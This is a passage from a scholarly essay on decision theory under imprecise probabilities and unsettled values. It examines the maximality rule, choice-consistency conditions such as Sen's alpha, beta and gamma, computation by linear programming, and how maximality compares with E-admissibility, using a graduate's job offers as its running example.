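Seamus Bradley argues that we can do without optimality. Suppose that preferences are transitive and that x is optimal. If y is maximal, then x is at least as good as y but not strictly preferred to it, so y must also be at least as good as x. By transitivity, y is then at least as good as every other option, so it is optimal too. So whenever there are optimal options, they are exactly the maximal ones. The argument assumes that x is strictly preferred to y if x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. The definition of "beats" given above requires more than this.

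### What counts as beating

That definition requires a higher score under every function. The weaker definition, familiar from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem, allows ties under some functions, as long as none scores y lower and at least one scores it higher, so it rules out more options. For example, a menu might contain Teaching, at (5, 5), and the lottery between Law and Administration that ties with it under u₁, at (5, 5.75). The strict version of the rule permits both, but the weak version permits only the lottery, which is the only optimal option.

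There is a good argument for the weak version. If the graduate takes Teaching, she gives up something that one of her functions values and gains nothing by the other. Seamus Bradley thinks this is enough to rule an option out, and one of his examples shows how lenient the strict version can be. A coin has an unknown bias, and your set of probabilities for heads runs from 0 to 1. You can have one of two free bets, which pay £1 if the next toss lands heads or £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. If the coin lands heads with chance p, the single-toss bet is worth p pounds and the ten-toss bet is worth p¹⁰. The single-toss bet is worth more for every p except 0 and 1, where they tie. The strict version permits the ten-toss bet because of those two ties, but the weak version rules it out.

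But if the prize on the ten-toss bet rises to £1.01, that bet is worth more than the single-toss bet when p is above about 0.999, so neither version rules it out. Bradley grants that the rule is perhaps too permissive here. I think the problem is mostly the set of probabilities, which allows for a coin that always lands heads, because an extra penny is enough to undo whatever the weak version achieved.

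The statistician Peter Walley, who gave the maximality rule its standard form for sets of probabilities in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), took a position between the two. He describes an agent's beliefs by the prices she would pay for gambles. One gamble beats another if she would pay some positive price to swap the other for it, or if it pays at least as much in every state of the world and more in some state. The second condition rules out the original ten-toss bet, because the single-toss bet wins whenever the ten-toss bet does. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) first removes options that are beaten in this second way, and shows that the result matches Walley's on menus that satisfy a mild technical condition. *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for decision making with lower previsions* (Nakharutai, Troffaes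 and Caiado 2019) uses the strict version, which omits the second condition.

Richard Bradley's own proposal, strong maximality, is for agents whose preferences are not transitive. A teacher knows her students' marks only as ranges:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better at a subject only if their ranges do not overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so she ranks them equal. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, so she leaves them unranked. If she had to pick a student for a prize, the ordinary rule would eliminate Bob and permit Ann and Carol. Bradley objects that Bob and Carol rank equal, and an agent should permit both or neither of two equal options. Under strong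 maximality, we eliminate every option that another option beats, then every option ranked equal to one already eliminated, and repeat until no more can be eliminated. This eliminates Bob, then Carol, and leaves only Ann.

The principle is sound, but the example doesn't show that the teacher really thinks Bob and Carol are equal. If Bob got five more marks in maths, his range would become 61–70, still wholly below Carol's, so the teacher would still rank them level even though Bob had improved. By the sweetening test they are incomparable, so there is no reason to rule out Carol because Bob is ruled out. Strong maximality also permits choosing Carol if Bob was never a candidate, which is odd if the objection to her is that she isn't good enough.

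We need not settle the dispute for an agent with a representor. Such an agent is indifferent between two options only when every function in the representor gives them the same utility, so if it prefers a third option to one of them, it also prefers that option to the other. Bradley proves that the two rules agree whenever preferences are transitive.

### Menus with and without a maximal option

On a finite menu the rule always permits at least one option. We can start at any option and keep moving to one that beats it until we reach an option that nothing beats, which is maximal. Each move raises the score under every function, so we never return to an option we have left. On a menu of n options we therefore stop after at most n − 1 moves. If the graduate starts at Administration, she moves once, to Conservatory, and stops.

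The same argument works for the weak version, because no move lowers any function's score and every move raises at least one. Since "beats" is transitive, the option where we stop beats the one where we started. So whenever the rule excludes an option, the agent can choose a permitted one that beats it.

The proof relies on very few properties of utility functions. Richard Bradley shows that on finite menus the ordinary maximality rule always permits at least one option if and only if strict preferences never run in a circle. Strong maximality needs a slightly stronger condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura: if each option in a circle is at least as good as the next, none is strictly better than the next. Unanimous preference satisfies both conditions.

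An infinite menu may have no maximal option. Seamus Bradley gives the example of gambles that pay −1/n, one for each positive whole number n, which is like choosing n and paying a fine of £1/n. Every utility function that values money prefers a larger n, because the fine is smaller, so every option is worse than another and the rule permits none of them. This happens even though no fine exceeds £1, because the fines get closer and closer to zero without reaching it. If you could also choose to pay nothing, that would be the only maximal option.

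Ordinary utility maximisation also fails on this menu, so the failure is no special objection to the maximality rule. Troffaes, generalising a result of Walley's, proves that every compact menu has a maximal option. Compactness excludes menus that approach a limit without containing it. The set of all lotteries over the graduate's four offers is infinite but compact, so the rule permits at least one lottery.

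### Calculating the permitted set

With two utility functions, we can apply the rule by inspection. With a range of probabilities, we need a way to check infinitely many probability functions at once. For a given probability function p, the expected advantage of y over x is the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × (y(s) − x(s)), where y(s) is the utility of y in state s. If the set of probabilities is closed, y beats x exactly when the smallest expected advantage across the set is positive.

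Finding the smallest value is a linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The variables are the probabilities of the states, which must be at least zero, add up to 1, and respect any limits the agent's beliefs set. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

To check whether one option beats another under every probability function in the set, one must find the smallest difference between their expected utilities, rather than compare one option's worst case with the other's best. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, give an example with three states, whose probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ lie between 0.1 and 0.35, 0.2 and 0.4, and 0.35 and 0.65 respectively. Action y yields 0, 5 or 8, depending on the state, and action x yields 2, 6 or 5. The expected utility of y is between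 4.3 and 6.45 and that of x is between 4.15 and 5.1, so the ranges overlap. But the expected utility of y minus that of x is −2p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃. This is smallest when the third state is as unlikely as possible and the first as likely as possible, at probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. There it equals −0.70 − 0.30 + 1.05 = 0.05, which is positive, so y beats x. The overlap is misleading because the two options reach their extremes at different probabilities, whereas they should be compared under the same probability function.

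Troffaes works through a case with six options whose payoffs, in units of utility, depend on the toss of a coin. All we know is that the probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The advantage of one option over another changes at a constant rate as this probability rises, so its smallest value is at one end of the range. It is therefore enough to compute each option's expected utility at the two ends:

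| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at 0.28 | Expected utility at 0.70 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | permitted |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 | permitted |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | permitted |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.25 | struck out by 5 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | permitted |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 | struck out by 1 |

An option beats another if it is higher in both expected-utility columns. Nothing beats option 1, which is the highest at 0.70, or option 2, which is the highest at 0.28. Option 5 beats option 4 by 0.05 at one end and 1.10 at the other, and option 1 beats option 6 by 0.188 and 0.02. Nothing beats option 3, because every other option is lower at one end. Option 5, for example, is ahead by 0.07 at 0.28 but behind by 0.35 at 0.70. Nothing beats option 5 either. Like Teaching, it is permitted without being the best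 option at any probability in the range.

The verdict on option 6 depends on a narrow margin. If the range ran up to 0.75 instead, options 1 and 6 would both be worth 3 at the upper end, and option 1 would still be ahead everywhere else. The weak version would then rule out option 6, but the strict version would permit it. Walley's version would also permit it, because option 6 is worth more if the coin lands heads.

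A menu of k options has k(k − 1) ordered pairs, so checking every pair here takes 30 linear programmes. Nakharutai and colleagues halve the maximum number of programmes by sorting. They pick any one probability function from the set and rank the options by expected utility under it. No option can beat one that ranks above it, because it has no advantage under the chosen function, so we need only test each option against those ranked higher. The top option is maximal without any test. At a probability of 0.5, the coin options rank 3, 5, 2 and 1 (tied), 6, 4. If we test each option against those ranked higher, starting from the top, and stop as soon as one beats it, 12 programmes are enough.

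Christoph Jansen, Georg Schollmeyer and Thomas Augustin had proposed a different method in 2017, with one larger programme for each option. For each rival, the programme looks for a probability function under which the option does at least as well as that rival. The option is maximal if one exists for every rival. In tests on randomly generated problems, Nakharutai and colleagues found that their sorted method was faster in every scenario. They also tried a quick first pass that removes any option whose best case is below another's worst case. This doesn't change the result, since the maximality rule would exclude all such options anyway, but it sped up only the method with larger programmes.

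If probabilities and utilities both vary, the expected advantage multiplies one by the other, so minimising it is no longer a linear programme. However, the advantage is linear in each when the other is fixed. Suppose the probabilities and the utility functions each range over a polytope, a set with flat sides and finitely many corners, and take a pair at which the advantage is smallest. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its minimum at a corner, so we can move the probabilities to a corner without raising the advantage, and then do the same with the utility function. It is therefore enough to check pairs of corners. Jansen and colleagues avoid listing the corners of the set of utility functions by solving one linear programme in utilities for each corner of the set of probabilities. That works well if there are few such corners, but Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms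 for decision making under partial prior information*, warn that with m states there can be as many as m!, which is over three million for ten states.

The conservatory's grant gives a small example. Suppose that the graduate is deciding alone, that her probability for the grant can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and that her utility function can be any weighted average of u₁ and u₂. There are four pairs of corners. Here is the expected advantage of the deal (Conservatory if the grant comes, Law if not) over the lottery (Law with chance 0.4, Conservatory with chance 0.6):

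| Chance of the grant | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.8 | −1.4 | 1.4 |

The smallest value is −1.4, so the deal does not beat the lottery. The lottery's advantages over the deal are the same numbers with the signs reversed, so its smallest is also −1.4, and the rule permits both. The shortcut of checking the four corners is valid only because any of her probabilities can go with any of her utility functions. When she and her partner decide together, the representor has just two members, 0.5 paired with u₁ and 0.8 paired with u₂. The deal's smallest advantage is then 0.7, so the rule excludes the lottery, which checking all four corners would have wrongly permitted.

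## How the permitted set changes when the menu changes

The graduate's menu may change before Friday. The school could fill its post, the law firm could improve its terms, or a fifth employer could make her an offer. Decision theorists study such changes using consistency conditions, which restrict how the options permitted from one menu relate to those permitted from another. The maximality rule satisfies most of the standard conditions but fails one, which Amartya Sen called beta. That failure affects how we should understand a permitted set with several options.

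Below, C(A) is the permitted set that a choice function C returns from a menu A. All menus are finite except in one example.

### Removing an option

Seamus Bradley imagines a diner who picks chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, then switches to steak when the waiter says the fish has run out. This seems odd, because the diner had not wanted the fish. A condition that Sen labelled alpha excludes it by requiring that if x is in C(A), and B is a smaller menu made from A that still contains x, then x is in C(B).

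Maximality satisfies alpha. Every option in B is also in A, so if nothing in A beats x, nothing in B does either. If the law firm withdrew, the graduate could still take Conservatory or Teaching. A withdrawal can also add to the permitted set. If Conservatory withdrew instead, Administration would have the highest u₂ score of the three remaining offers, so none would beat it and the rule would permit it.

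Some violations of alpha look reasonable. In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean describes a diner who picks steak tartare when the menu also lists chicken and frogs' legs, but picks chicken when it lists only steak tartare and chicken. A natural explanation is that only a skilled kitchen should serve raw beef, and the diner takes frogs' legs on the menu as evidence that the kitchen is skilled.

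A representor cannot reproduce the diner's choices, because each of its functions gives an option the same score whatever else is available. To model the diner, we have to treat steak tartare from a kitchen that serves frogs' legs as a different option from steak tartare elsewhere. That is sensible here, but if we could redescribe options whenever we liked, no choice would violate alpha. So alpha constrains choice only if we decide beforehand what counts as the same option.

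### Combining menus

Sen's condition gamma requires that if x is in C(A) and in C(B), it is also in C(A ∪ B), the permitted set from the two menus combined. If steak is permitted when the only alternative is fish, and also when the only alternative is chicken, it must be permitted when all three are available. Maximality satisfies gamma because every option on the combined menu comes from A or from B, and nothing on either menu beats x.

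Gamma explains why the rule permits Teaching. Teaching is permitted when the only alternative is Law and when the only alternative is Conservatory, so gamma requires that it be permitted when all three are available. Anyone who would exclude it from the three-way choice because it is best under neither function must either exclude it from one of the pairs too, which would be hard to justify, or reject gamma, as supporters of E-admissibility do.

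Given alpha and gamma, what the agent may choose from each pair determines what she may choose from any finite menu. If x is in C(A), alpha implies that x is also permitted in every pair of x and another option in A. Conversely, if x is permitted in all those pairs, we can combine them one at a time until we have rebuilt A, and gamma keeps x permitted at each step.

### Discarding what the rule excludes

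Even if a choice rule satisfies alpha and gamma, an excluded option can affect which of the others are permitted. Suppose the graduate consults four relatives about Law, Conservatory and Teaching, and excludes an offer if at least three of them prefer the same alternative to it. Two relatives rank the offers Law, Conservatory, Teaching. The third ranks them Teaching, Law, Conservatory, and the fourth ranks them Conservatory, Teaching, Law. Three relatives prefer Law to Conservatory, three prefer Conservatory to Teaching, and they split evenly between Law and Teaching, so she may take only Law. If the conservatory withdraws its offer, Teaching is no longer excluded, and she may take either Law or Teaching.

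Under a condition named after Mark Aizerman, deleting only options outside C(A) never makes another excluded option permitted. In symbols, if C(A) ⊆ B ⊆ A, then C(B) ⊆ C(A). Alpha guarantees that the permitted options stay permitted, so the two conditions together imply that the permitted set doesn't change.

Maximality satisfies Aizerman's condition because unanimous preference is transitive. As the previous section showed, whenever the rule excludes an option from a finite menu, some permitted option beats it. That permitted option remains when we delete excluded options, and still beats it. The relatives' rule lacks this property because the only offer that defeats Teaching is itself excluded.

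When a menu is infinite, deleting excluded options can change which of the remaining options are permitted. Jasper De Bock (2020), in *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders*, mentions the task of choosing the highest natural number. The maximality rule excludes every number, because there is always a higher one. If we then delete every number except 7, the rule permits 7, even though we deleted only excluded options.

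On finite menus, the graduate can also apply the rule in stages and get the same result. Suppose she first considers Law and Teaching and keeps both, then considers Conservatory and Administration and keeps only Conservatory. When she applies the rule to the three offers she kept, it permits all three, just as it did when she considered the four offers together. This property is called path independence: C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

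Path independence follows from alpha and Aizerman's condition. By alpha, any option in C(A ∪ B) is also permitted in whichever of A and B it came from, so it reaches the final round, C(A) ∪ C(B). By alpha again, it is permitted there too. The final round therefore leaves out only options that C excludes from the full menu, so Aizerman's condition ensures that no option excluded from the full menu becomes permitted in the final round. According to *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski showed in 1981 that path independence is equivalent to the two conditions together.

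To update the permitted set when a new offer arrives, the graduate therefore needs to compare the offer only with Law, Conservatory and Teaching. Suppose an orchestra offers her a post as librarian, scored (2.5, 8.5). Conservatory beats it, so the permitted set stays the same. Suppose instead that an academy offers her a well-paid post with some music in it, scored (10.5, 5.5). Nothing beats Academy, so it joins the permitted set, and Law and Teaching leave because Academy beats them both.

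In the second case, if she picks at random with equal chances, the extra offer makes her more likely to take an old one. With three permitted offers, she takes Conservatory with probability 1/3. Once the academy's offer arrives, only two offers are permitted, and the probability rises to 1/2. She can avoid this by using unequal weights. If Law, Conservatory and Teaching each have a weight of 1 and Academy has a weight of 2, the probability of Conservatory stays at 1/3.

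*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) studies when such weights exist. They always exist for choices based on a strict partial order, which is a transitive "better than" relation that may leave some pairs of options unranked. We can give each option more weight than all the options below it combined, so a new option always adds at least as much weight as it removes. No weights would work for the relatives' rule. From Law and Teaching, the graduate would sometimes choose Teaching, but if Conservatory were added to the menu, she would be certain to choose Law.

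### The condition that maximality violates

Under Beta, if x and y are both in C(A) and we enlarge the menu A, the new permitted set must contain both or neither. Bradley calls this "all-or-nothing".

Suppose the law firm creates a second post, Law+, which resembles the first but pays more and scores (10.5, 2.5). The original post is still available. Law+ beats Law under both functions, so the rule excludes Law. But Law+ does not beat Conservatory or Teaching, which score 9 and 5 under u₂. Adding Law+ therefore removes Law from the permitted set but leaves Conservatory in it.

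The same thing happens when only the agent's beliefs are unsettled. In one of Bradley's examples, a coin has an unknown bias, and one bet pays £10 if it lands heads while another pays £10 if it lands tails. Neither beats the other. A third bet then becomes available, paying £11 on heads and £1 on tails. It pays £1 more than the first bet whatever happens, so the first bet is no longer permitted. The second bet still is, because it would be worth much more than the third if the coin nearly always landed tails.

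An agent with one utility function cannot violate beta, because two options that are both best on a menu have the same score, and any added option that outscores one also outscores the other. Dean presents the classic theorem that a choice function over a finite set of options satisfies alpha and beta if and only if some utility function gives the highest score on each menu to exactly the permitted options. So for anyone who accepts alpha, insisting on beta amounts to insisting on a complete ranking.

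Beta is also the small-improvement test applied to menus. Suppose an agent who follows the maximality rule has no preference between x and y but prefers z to x. She may choose either x or y when they are the only options. Adding z rules out x, so beta requires that y be ruled out too. Since she does not prefer x to y, this can happen only if she prefers z to y. Beta therefore requires every improvement on x to be better than y as well, which would be reasonable if x and y were equally good. To defend beta in the graduate's case, we would have to explain why Conservatory becomes unacceptable when a law firm offers a better-paid legal job.

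Bradley does not consider the violation a flaw, because he thinks beta makes sense only when we evaluate options on a single scale. He illustrates this with the economist Robert Sugden's example of two racing cars, one faster and the other more manoeuvrable. The faster car wins when the two race alone, and the other wins when there is more traffic on the track. The example does not suit his purpose, because beta applies to options that are permitted together and only one car wins the two-car race. It violates alpha instead, since the manoeuvrable car wins on the crowded track but loses when we remove the traffic. His general point stands without the example, because Law and Conservatory are good in different ways.

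The maximality rule does satisfy beta in one extreme case. If the graduate had two utility functions that were exact opposites, so that whatever raised one lowered the other, no option would beat any other, and the rule would permit every option on every menu. An agent who was indifferent among all the options would have the same permitted sets, so we could not tell from those sets whether the graduate was torn or indifferent.

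### Choice functions that maximality can reproduce

A choice function might satisfy alpha, gamma and Aizerman's condition without being defined by utilities. Sen proved in 1971 that alpha and gamma hold if and only if the permitted options on each menu are the maximal elements of some relation without cycles. Thomas Schwartz proved in 1976 that adding Aizerman's condition makes this relation transitive, so all three conditions hold exactly when the permitted options are the maximal elements of a strict partial order. *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (Brandt and Dong 2022) gives short proofs of both results.

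We can recover the order by defining x to beat y when C returns only x from {x, y}. Alpha and gamma ensure that these choices from pairs determine the choices from all larger menus. To show that the order is transitive, suppose that x beats y and y beats z. By alpha, neither y nor z is permitted in the menu {x, y, z}, so the permitted set is {x}. By Aizerman's condition, z is still not permitted after we delete y, so x beats z.

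None of the three conditions follows from the other two. The table compares maximality with three other choice functions, each of which violates exactly one condition. The last function is an abstract example from Brandt and Dong, with the offers in place of letters.

| Menu | Maximality | Best under u₁ or u₂ | Relatives' rule | Brandt and Dong's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Conservatory, Teaching | all three | Law, Conservatory | Law | Law, Conservatory |
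| Law, Conservatory | both | both | Law | Law |
| Law, Teaching | both | both | both | Law |
| Conservatory, Teaching | both | both | Conservatory | Conservatory |
| Condition violated | none | gamma | Aizerman's | alpha |

The second rule in the table satisfies path independence. According to *Choice and Market Design* (2021), a choice function is path independent if and only if it collects the top option from each ranking in some list of complete rankings. So path independence alone cannot single out maximality, which differs from the second rule in satisfying gamma.

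It remains to show that every strict partial order comes from a set of complete rankings, so that maximality with a suitable representor produces the same choices. The proof relies on a theorem that Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930. In the version stated in *Rational Choice on Arbitrary Domains* (Bossert and Suzumura 2005), any transitive and reflexive relation has a complete and transitive extension that preserves its strict preferences.

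Suppose that x does not beat another option y. We can place y above x and add whatever follows by transitivity. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would require x to be above y already. By Szpilrajn's theorem, we can then extend the result to a complete ranking that respects all the agent's preferences and places y above x. So x beats y exactly when every complete ranking that respects her preferences places x above y. With finitely many options, we can number the places in each ranking from the bottom up and use the numbers as utilities.

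The graduate's only preference among her four offers is for Conservatory over Administration. Twelve of the 24 possible rankings put Conservatory above Administration, and together they yield her permitted set from every menu of these offers. The two rankings given by u₁ and u₂ yield the same sets on their own, so we cannot tell from her choices from these menus which rankings are in her representor.

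Permitted sets from menus of jobs also don't show the size of the scores. If we raised Teaching's u₁ score from 5 to 9, Law would still be first under u₁ and Teaching second, so none of these permitted sets would change, but her choices between lotteries would. The lottery with a 0.4 chance of Law and a 0.6 chance of Administration beats Teaching at (5, 5) but would not beat it at (9, 5), because the lottery's expected utility under u₁ is 5.2. To show that a choice function comes from expected utilities, we need conditions on choices between risky options.

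### De Bock's theorem for gambles

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, gives such conditions for an agent with settled tastes and unsettled beliefs. The options are gambles, whose payoffs in utility depend on the state of the world. De Bock proves that a choice function is Archimedean and binary if and only if it applies the maximality rule with some non-empty set of probability functions. The conditions themselves do not refer to a set of probabilities.

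A choice function is binary if it permits an option from a menu exactly when it permits that option in a pairwise choice against each other option on the menu. On finite menus, a choice function is binary if and only if it satisfies both alpha and gamma.

"Archimedean" covers several requirements. One is that adding the same gamble to every option must not change which options are excluded. Another comes from interpreting the exclusion of u as a conviction that the menu contains something better, where v is better than u if the agent would pay some positive price to swap u for v. Such a swap is called good. Swapping an option for itself is not good, a swap that is certain to gain at least some fixed amount is good, and any sum or positive multiple of good swaps is good. So if swapping u for v and swapping v for w are both good, their sum, which swaps u for w, is also good. "Better" is therefore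 transitive, which yields Aizerman's condition.

One of Bradley's examples illustrates these requirements. A coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads. Bet c pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet d pays £2 on heads and £8 on tails. The expected advantage of c over d is 16p − 8 pounds, which may be positive or negative, so the maximality rule permits both. In a second version, a fair die is also rolled. If it lands odd, the bets pay as before, and if it lands even, both pay £6 on tails and nothing on heads. The advantage of c is then 8p − 4 pounds, which has the same sign as before at each value of p, so the rule still permits both. A rule that compared worst cases would switch from d to c, because d's worst expected payoff is higher than c's without the die (£2 against nothing) and lower with it (£1 against £3).

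The last requirement is that a good swap must still be good after the agent pays some small fee, though she need not know how small. De Bock motivates this with someone who believes that a coin is unfair and has no other view about its bias. Suppose she can bet that two tosses will match, winning £1 if they do and losing £1 if they don't. If p is the probability of heads, the bet is worth (2p − 1)² pounds, which is positive unless p is exactly 1/2, so she should prefer betting to not betting. But she can't be sure that any particular fee is worth paying, because p could be arbitrarily close to 1/2. De Bock's earlier work used a stricter condition that required a single known fee, which would have excluded her.

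These requirements still allow an agent to exclude an option without knowing which rival is better. Suppose she is certain that the chance of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9. She can bet £1 on heads at even odds, bet £1 on tails at even odds, or not bet. One of the bets is better than not betting, but she doesn't know which. An Archimedean choice function may exclude not betting from the menu of three while permitting it when only one of the bets is available. Binariness forbids this, so the maximality rule permits all three options. If we replace binariness with a condition on mixtures that De Bock calls mixingness, we get E-admissibility. If we impose both conditions, the set shrinks to a single probability function.

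One direction of the proof begins with an option u that the agent may choose from a menu. Since her choices are binary, she may also choose u from the pair {u, v} for each rival v on the menu. From the Archimedean conditions, De Bock derives a probability function that gives v no higher an expected utility than u. As in the maximality rule, this function may differ from rival to rival. The hard part is to show that each function is also consistent with the agent's other exclusions. Every function that is consistent with them belongs to the largest set of probability functions that represents her choices.

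De Bock uses the strict version of maximality, but the theorem also covers the weak version, which allows ties, when there are finitely many states and the set of probabilities has finitely many corners. One option is at least as good as another at every corner, and better at one or more, exactly when it is strictly better under every average that gives each corner some weight. So the weak version with the full set permits the same options as the strict version with the set's boundary removed. For a single toss of a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, this means removing the end points 0 and 1.

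### What it means to be permitted

In the talk that accompanied his paper, Bradley listed three ways to interpret a permitted set. On the strong reading, the permitted options are tied for best. On the weak reading, every permitted option is better than every excluded one. On the very weak reading, we know only that the best option is in the set.

The strong reading is wrong for maximality, because of the beta violation. If Law and Conservatory were equally good, Law+ would be better than both. An opponent could reply that they are equally good but that being equally good is not transitive. The theorems do not rule this out. Brandt and Dong state them for complete relations, under which two options are indifferent whenever neither beats the other. Bossert and Suzumura think that intransitive indifference is common, because people cannot perceive small differences, such as a slight change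 in the sugar in their coffee. That doesn't explain the graduate's case, because the differences between Law and Conservatory are large and she can see them.

The weak reading also fails if "better" means unanimously preferred. Law is permitted and Administration is excluded, but Law is not better than Administration, which outscores it by 8 to 2 under u₂. The graduate should reject Administration because of Conservatory, not Law. Bradley notes that "better" need not denote a ranking here. It could mean only that the excluded options have a flaw that the permitted ones lack. For maximality, the flaw is that some other available option is unanimously preferred, and the weak reading is correct in that sense.

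The very weak reading assumes that there is a best option. This is reasonable if the graduate has a definite ranking but doesn't know whether u₁ or u₂ represents it. An option that is best under either function is always in the permitted set, because nothing can beat it under that function. But the set may also contain options she knows are not best, such as Teaching. If her values are unsettled, there may be no best option.

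Bradley reduces the matter to the two attitudes described earlier, endorsing every option in C(A) or only advising against the rest. He recommends the second for maximality, which he regards as a necessary but not sufficient condition on rational choice. De Bock favours a similar interpretation, in which the agent rejects the excluded options but the others are "not necessarily 'chosen'", because she lacks the information to decide between them. De Bock also describes the remaining options as incomparable, which is slightly too strong. If two jobs scored the same under every function and nothing beat them, both would be in the permitted set, and the graduate would be indifferent between them.

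Under the second attitude, an agent can consistently use further considerations to choose within the set. In a model from Nishimura and Ok's *Preference Structures* (2018), the agent first eliminates whatever is worse according to the rankings she is sure of, then narrows down the rest using a second relation she is less sure of.

The diner who switched from chicken to steak may not have violated alpha, because alpha is a condition on permitted sets and we know only which dishes he picked. If chicken and steak are incomparable for him, both were permitted before the fish ran out and both are permitted afterwards, so he can order either dish each time without violating alpha. He would violate it only if chicken stopped being permitted when the fish ran out.

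## Maximality compared with E-admissibility

Under the maximality rule the graduate may become a teacher, although Teaching is not the best of her four offers under either utility function. Isaac Levi thought that a rational agent should never choose such an option, and in 1974 he proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility (the E stands for "expectation"), which permits an option only if it is best on the menu according to at least one member of the representor. Under this rule the graduate may take Law, which is best under u₁, or Conservatory, which is best under u₂, but neither of the other two.

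### One function against every rival

Let A be the menu and U the representor. An option x in A is

- maximal if, for every y in A, some u in U gives u(x) ≥ u(y);
- E-admissible if some u in U gives u(x) ≥ u(y) for every y in A.

As Seamus Bradley points out, maximality and E-admissibility differ in little more than the order of "for every" and "for some". An option is maximal if, for every rival, some function in the set ranks it at least as high as that rival. It is E-admissible if one function in the set ranks it at least as high as every rival. Every E-admissible option is therefore maximal. The rules can disagree only when the agent has three or more options, because with two options there is only one rival.

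Teaching is maximal because u₂ ranks it above Law and u₁ ranks it above the other two offers, but no weighted average of the two functions ranks it first. If u₁ has weight w and u₂ has weight 1 − w, Teaching always scores 5, Law scores 2 + 8w and Conservatory scores 9 − 6w. Law scores above 5 when w is more than 3/8, and Conservatory does when w is less than 2/3, so at least one of them beats Teaching at every weight. Teaching comes closest at equal weights, where Law and Conservatory both score 6.

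If the school had offered more, so that Teaching scored (6.2, 6.2), Teaching would win at equal weights. E-admissibility would then permit it if the representor contained the averages of u₁ and u₂, but not if it contained only u₁ and u₂. Maximality would permit it either way. So including the averages can change which options E-admissibility permits, even though it makes no difference to pairwise comparisons. Levi requires the set of probabilities to be convex, so it contains the averages of its members, but Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane do not require this.

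The rules can also give different results when only beliefs are unsettled. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003), Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues describe three bets on which of two states will occur. Bet f pays 1 in state one and nothing in state two, bet g does the reverse, and h pays 0.4 in both. The agent's probability p for state one runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Since f is worth p and g is worth 1 − p, h is worth more than f when p is below 0.4 and more than g when p is above 0.6. No bet is worth more than another for every p, so all three are maximal. But whatever p is, either f or g is worth at least 0.5, so h is never best and E-admissibility excludes it.

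Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, propose a criterion between E-admissibility and maximality. It lets the probability function change from rival to rival, but only within a tolerance that the agent sets. h does at least as well as f only if p is at most 0.4, and at least as well as g only if p is at least 0.6. If we measure distance by the difference in p, h is permitted only at a tolerance of 0.2 or more. A tolerance of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough one gives maximality.

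### Options that a mixture beats

If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide between f and g, she expects 0.5 in each state, so the mixture beats h. So does any mixture that gives f a probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. Likewise, a graduate who tosses a fair coin between Law and Conservatory has expected utilities of 6.5 and 5.5, both above Teaching's 5.

A lemma in a 1984 game theory paper by the economist David Pearce shows that such a mixture always exists. If there are finitely many states and options, and an option is not best under any probability function over the states, then some mixture of the options on the menu has higher expected utility than that option in every state. The converse also holds, because a mixture's expected utility under any one function is an average of its components' expected utilities and cannot exceed the highest of them. So if an option is best under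 some function, no mixture has higher expected utility under that function.

The proof of the lemma treats the problem as a game. You choose a mixture, an opponent chooses the probabilities of the states, and you win your mixture's expected advantage over h. If the opponent chooses first, you can always win something, because under any probabilities some option is worth more than h. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, you can guarantee the same amount when you choose first. So a single mixture wins whatever probabilities the opponent chooses, including those that make one state certain. In this game the opponent's best choice is p = 1/2, which limits your winnings to 0.1, and the even mixture of f and g guarantees you that amount.

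The same argument works with utility functions in place of states. The opponent now picks the weights on u₁ and u₂ to make the best offer's lead over Teaching as small as possible. Equal weights do this, and they leave Law and Conservatory each one point ahead of Teaching. Some lottery must therefore lead Teaching by one point under both functions. This lottery gives Law with probability 3/7 and Conservatory with probability 4/7, and it scores (6, 6).

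Pearce's lemma applies to the set of all probability functions, but an agent's set usually leaves some out. Walley's theorem covers such sets when they are closed and convex. If the menu also contains all mixtures of its options, the maximal options are exactly the E-admissible ones. We can prove this with the same game by making the opponent choose from the agent's set. Schervish and colleagues reprove the theorem and show that it also holds for open convex sets if the menu consists of the mixtures of finitely many options.

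### When the set is not closed or not convex

An agent whose set is neither closed nor open can have options that are maximal but not E-admissible even when every mixture is available. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three states, whose probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
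| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 + p₂ − 2p₁ |

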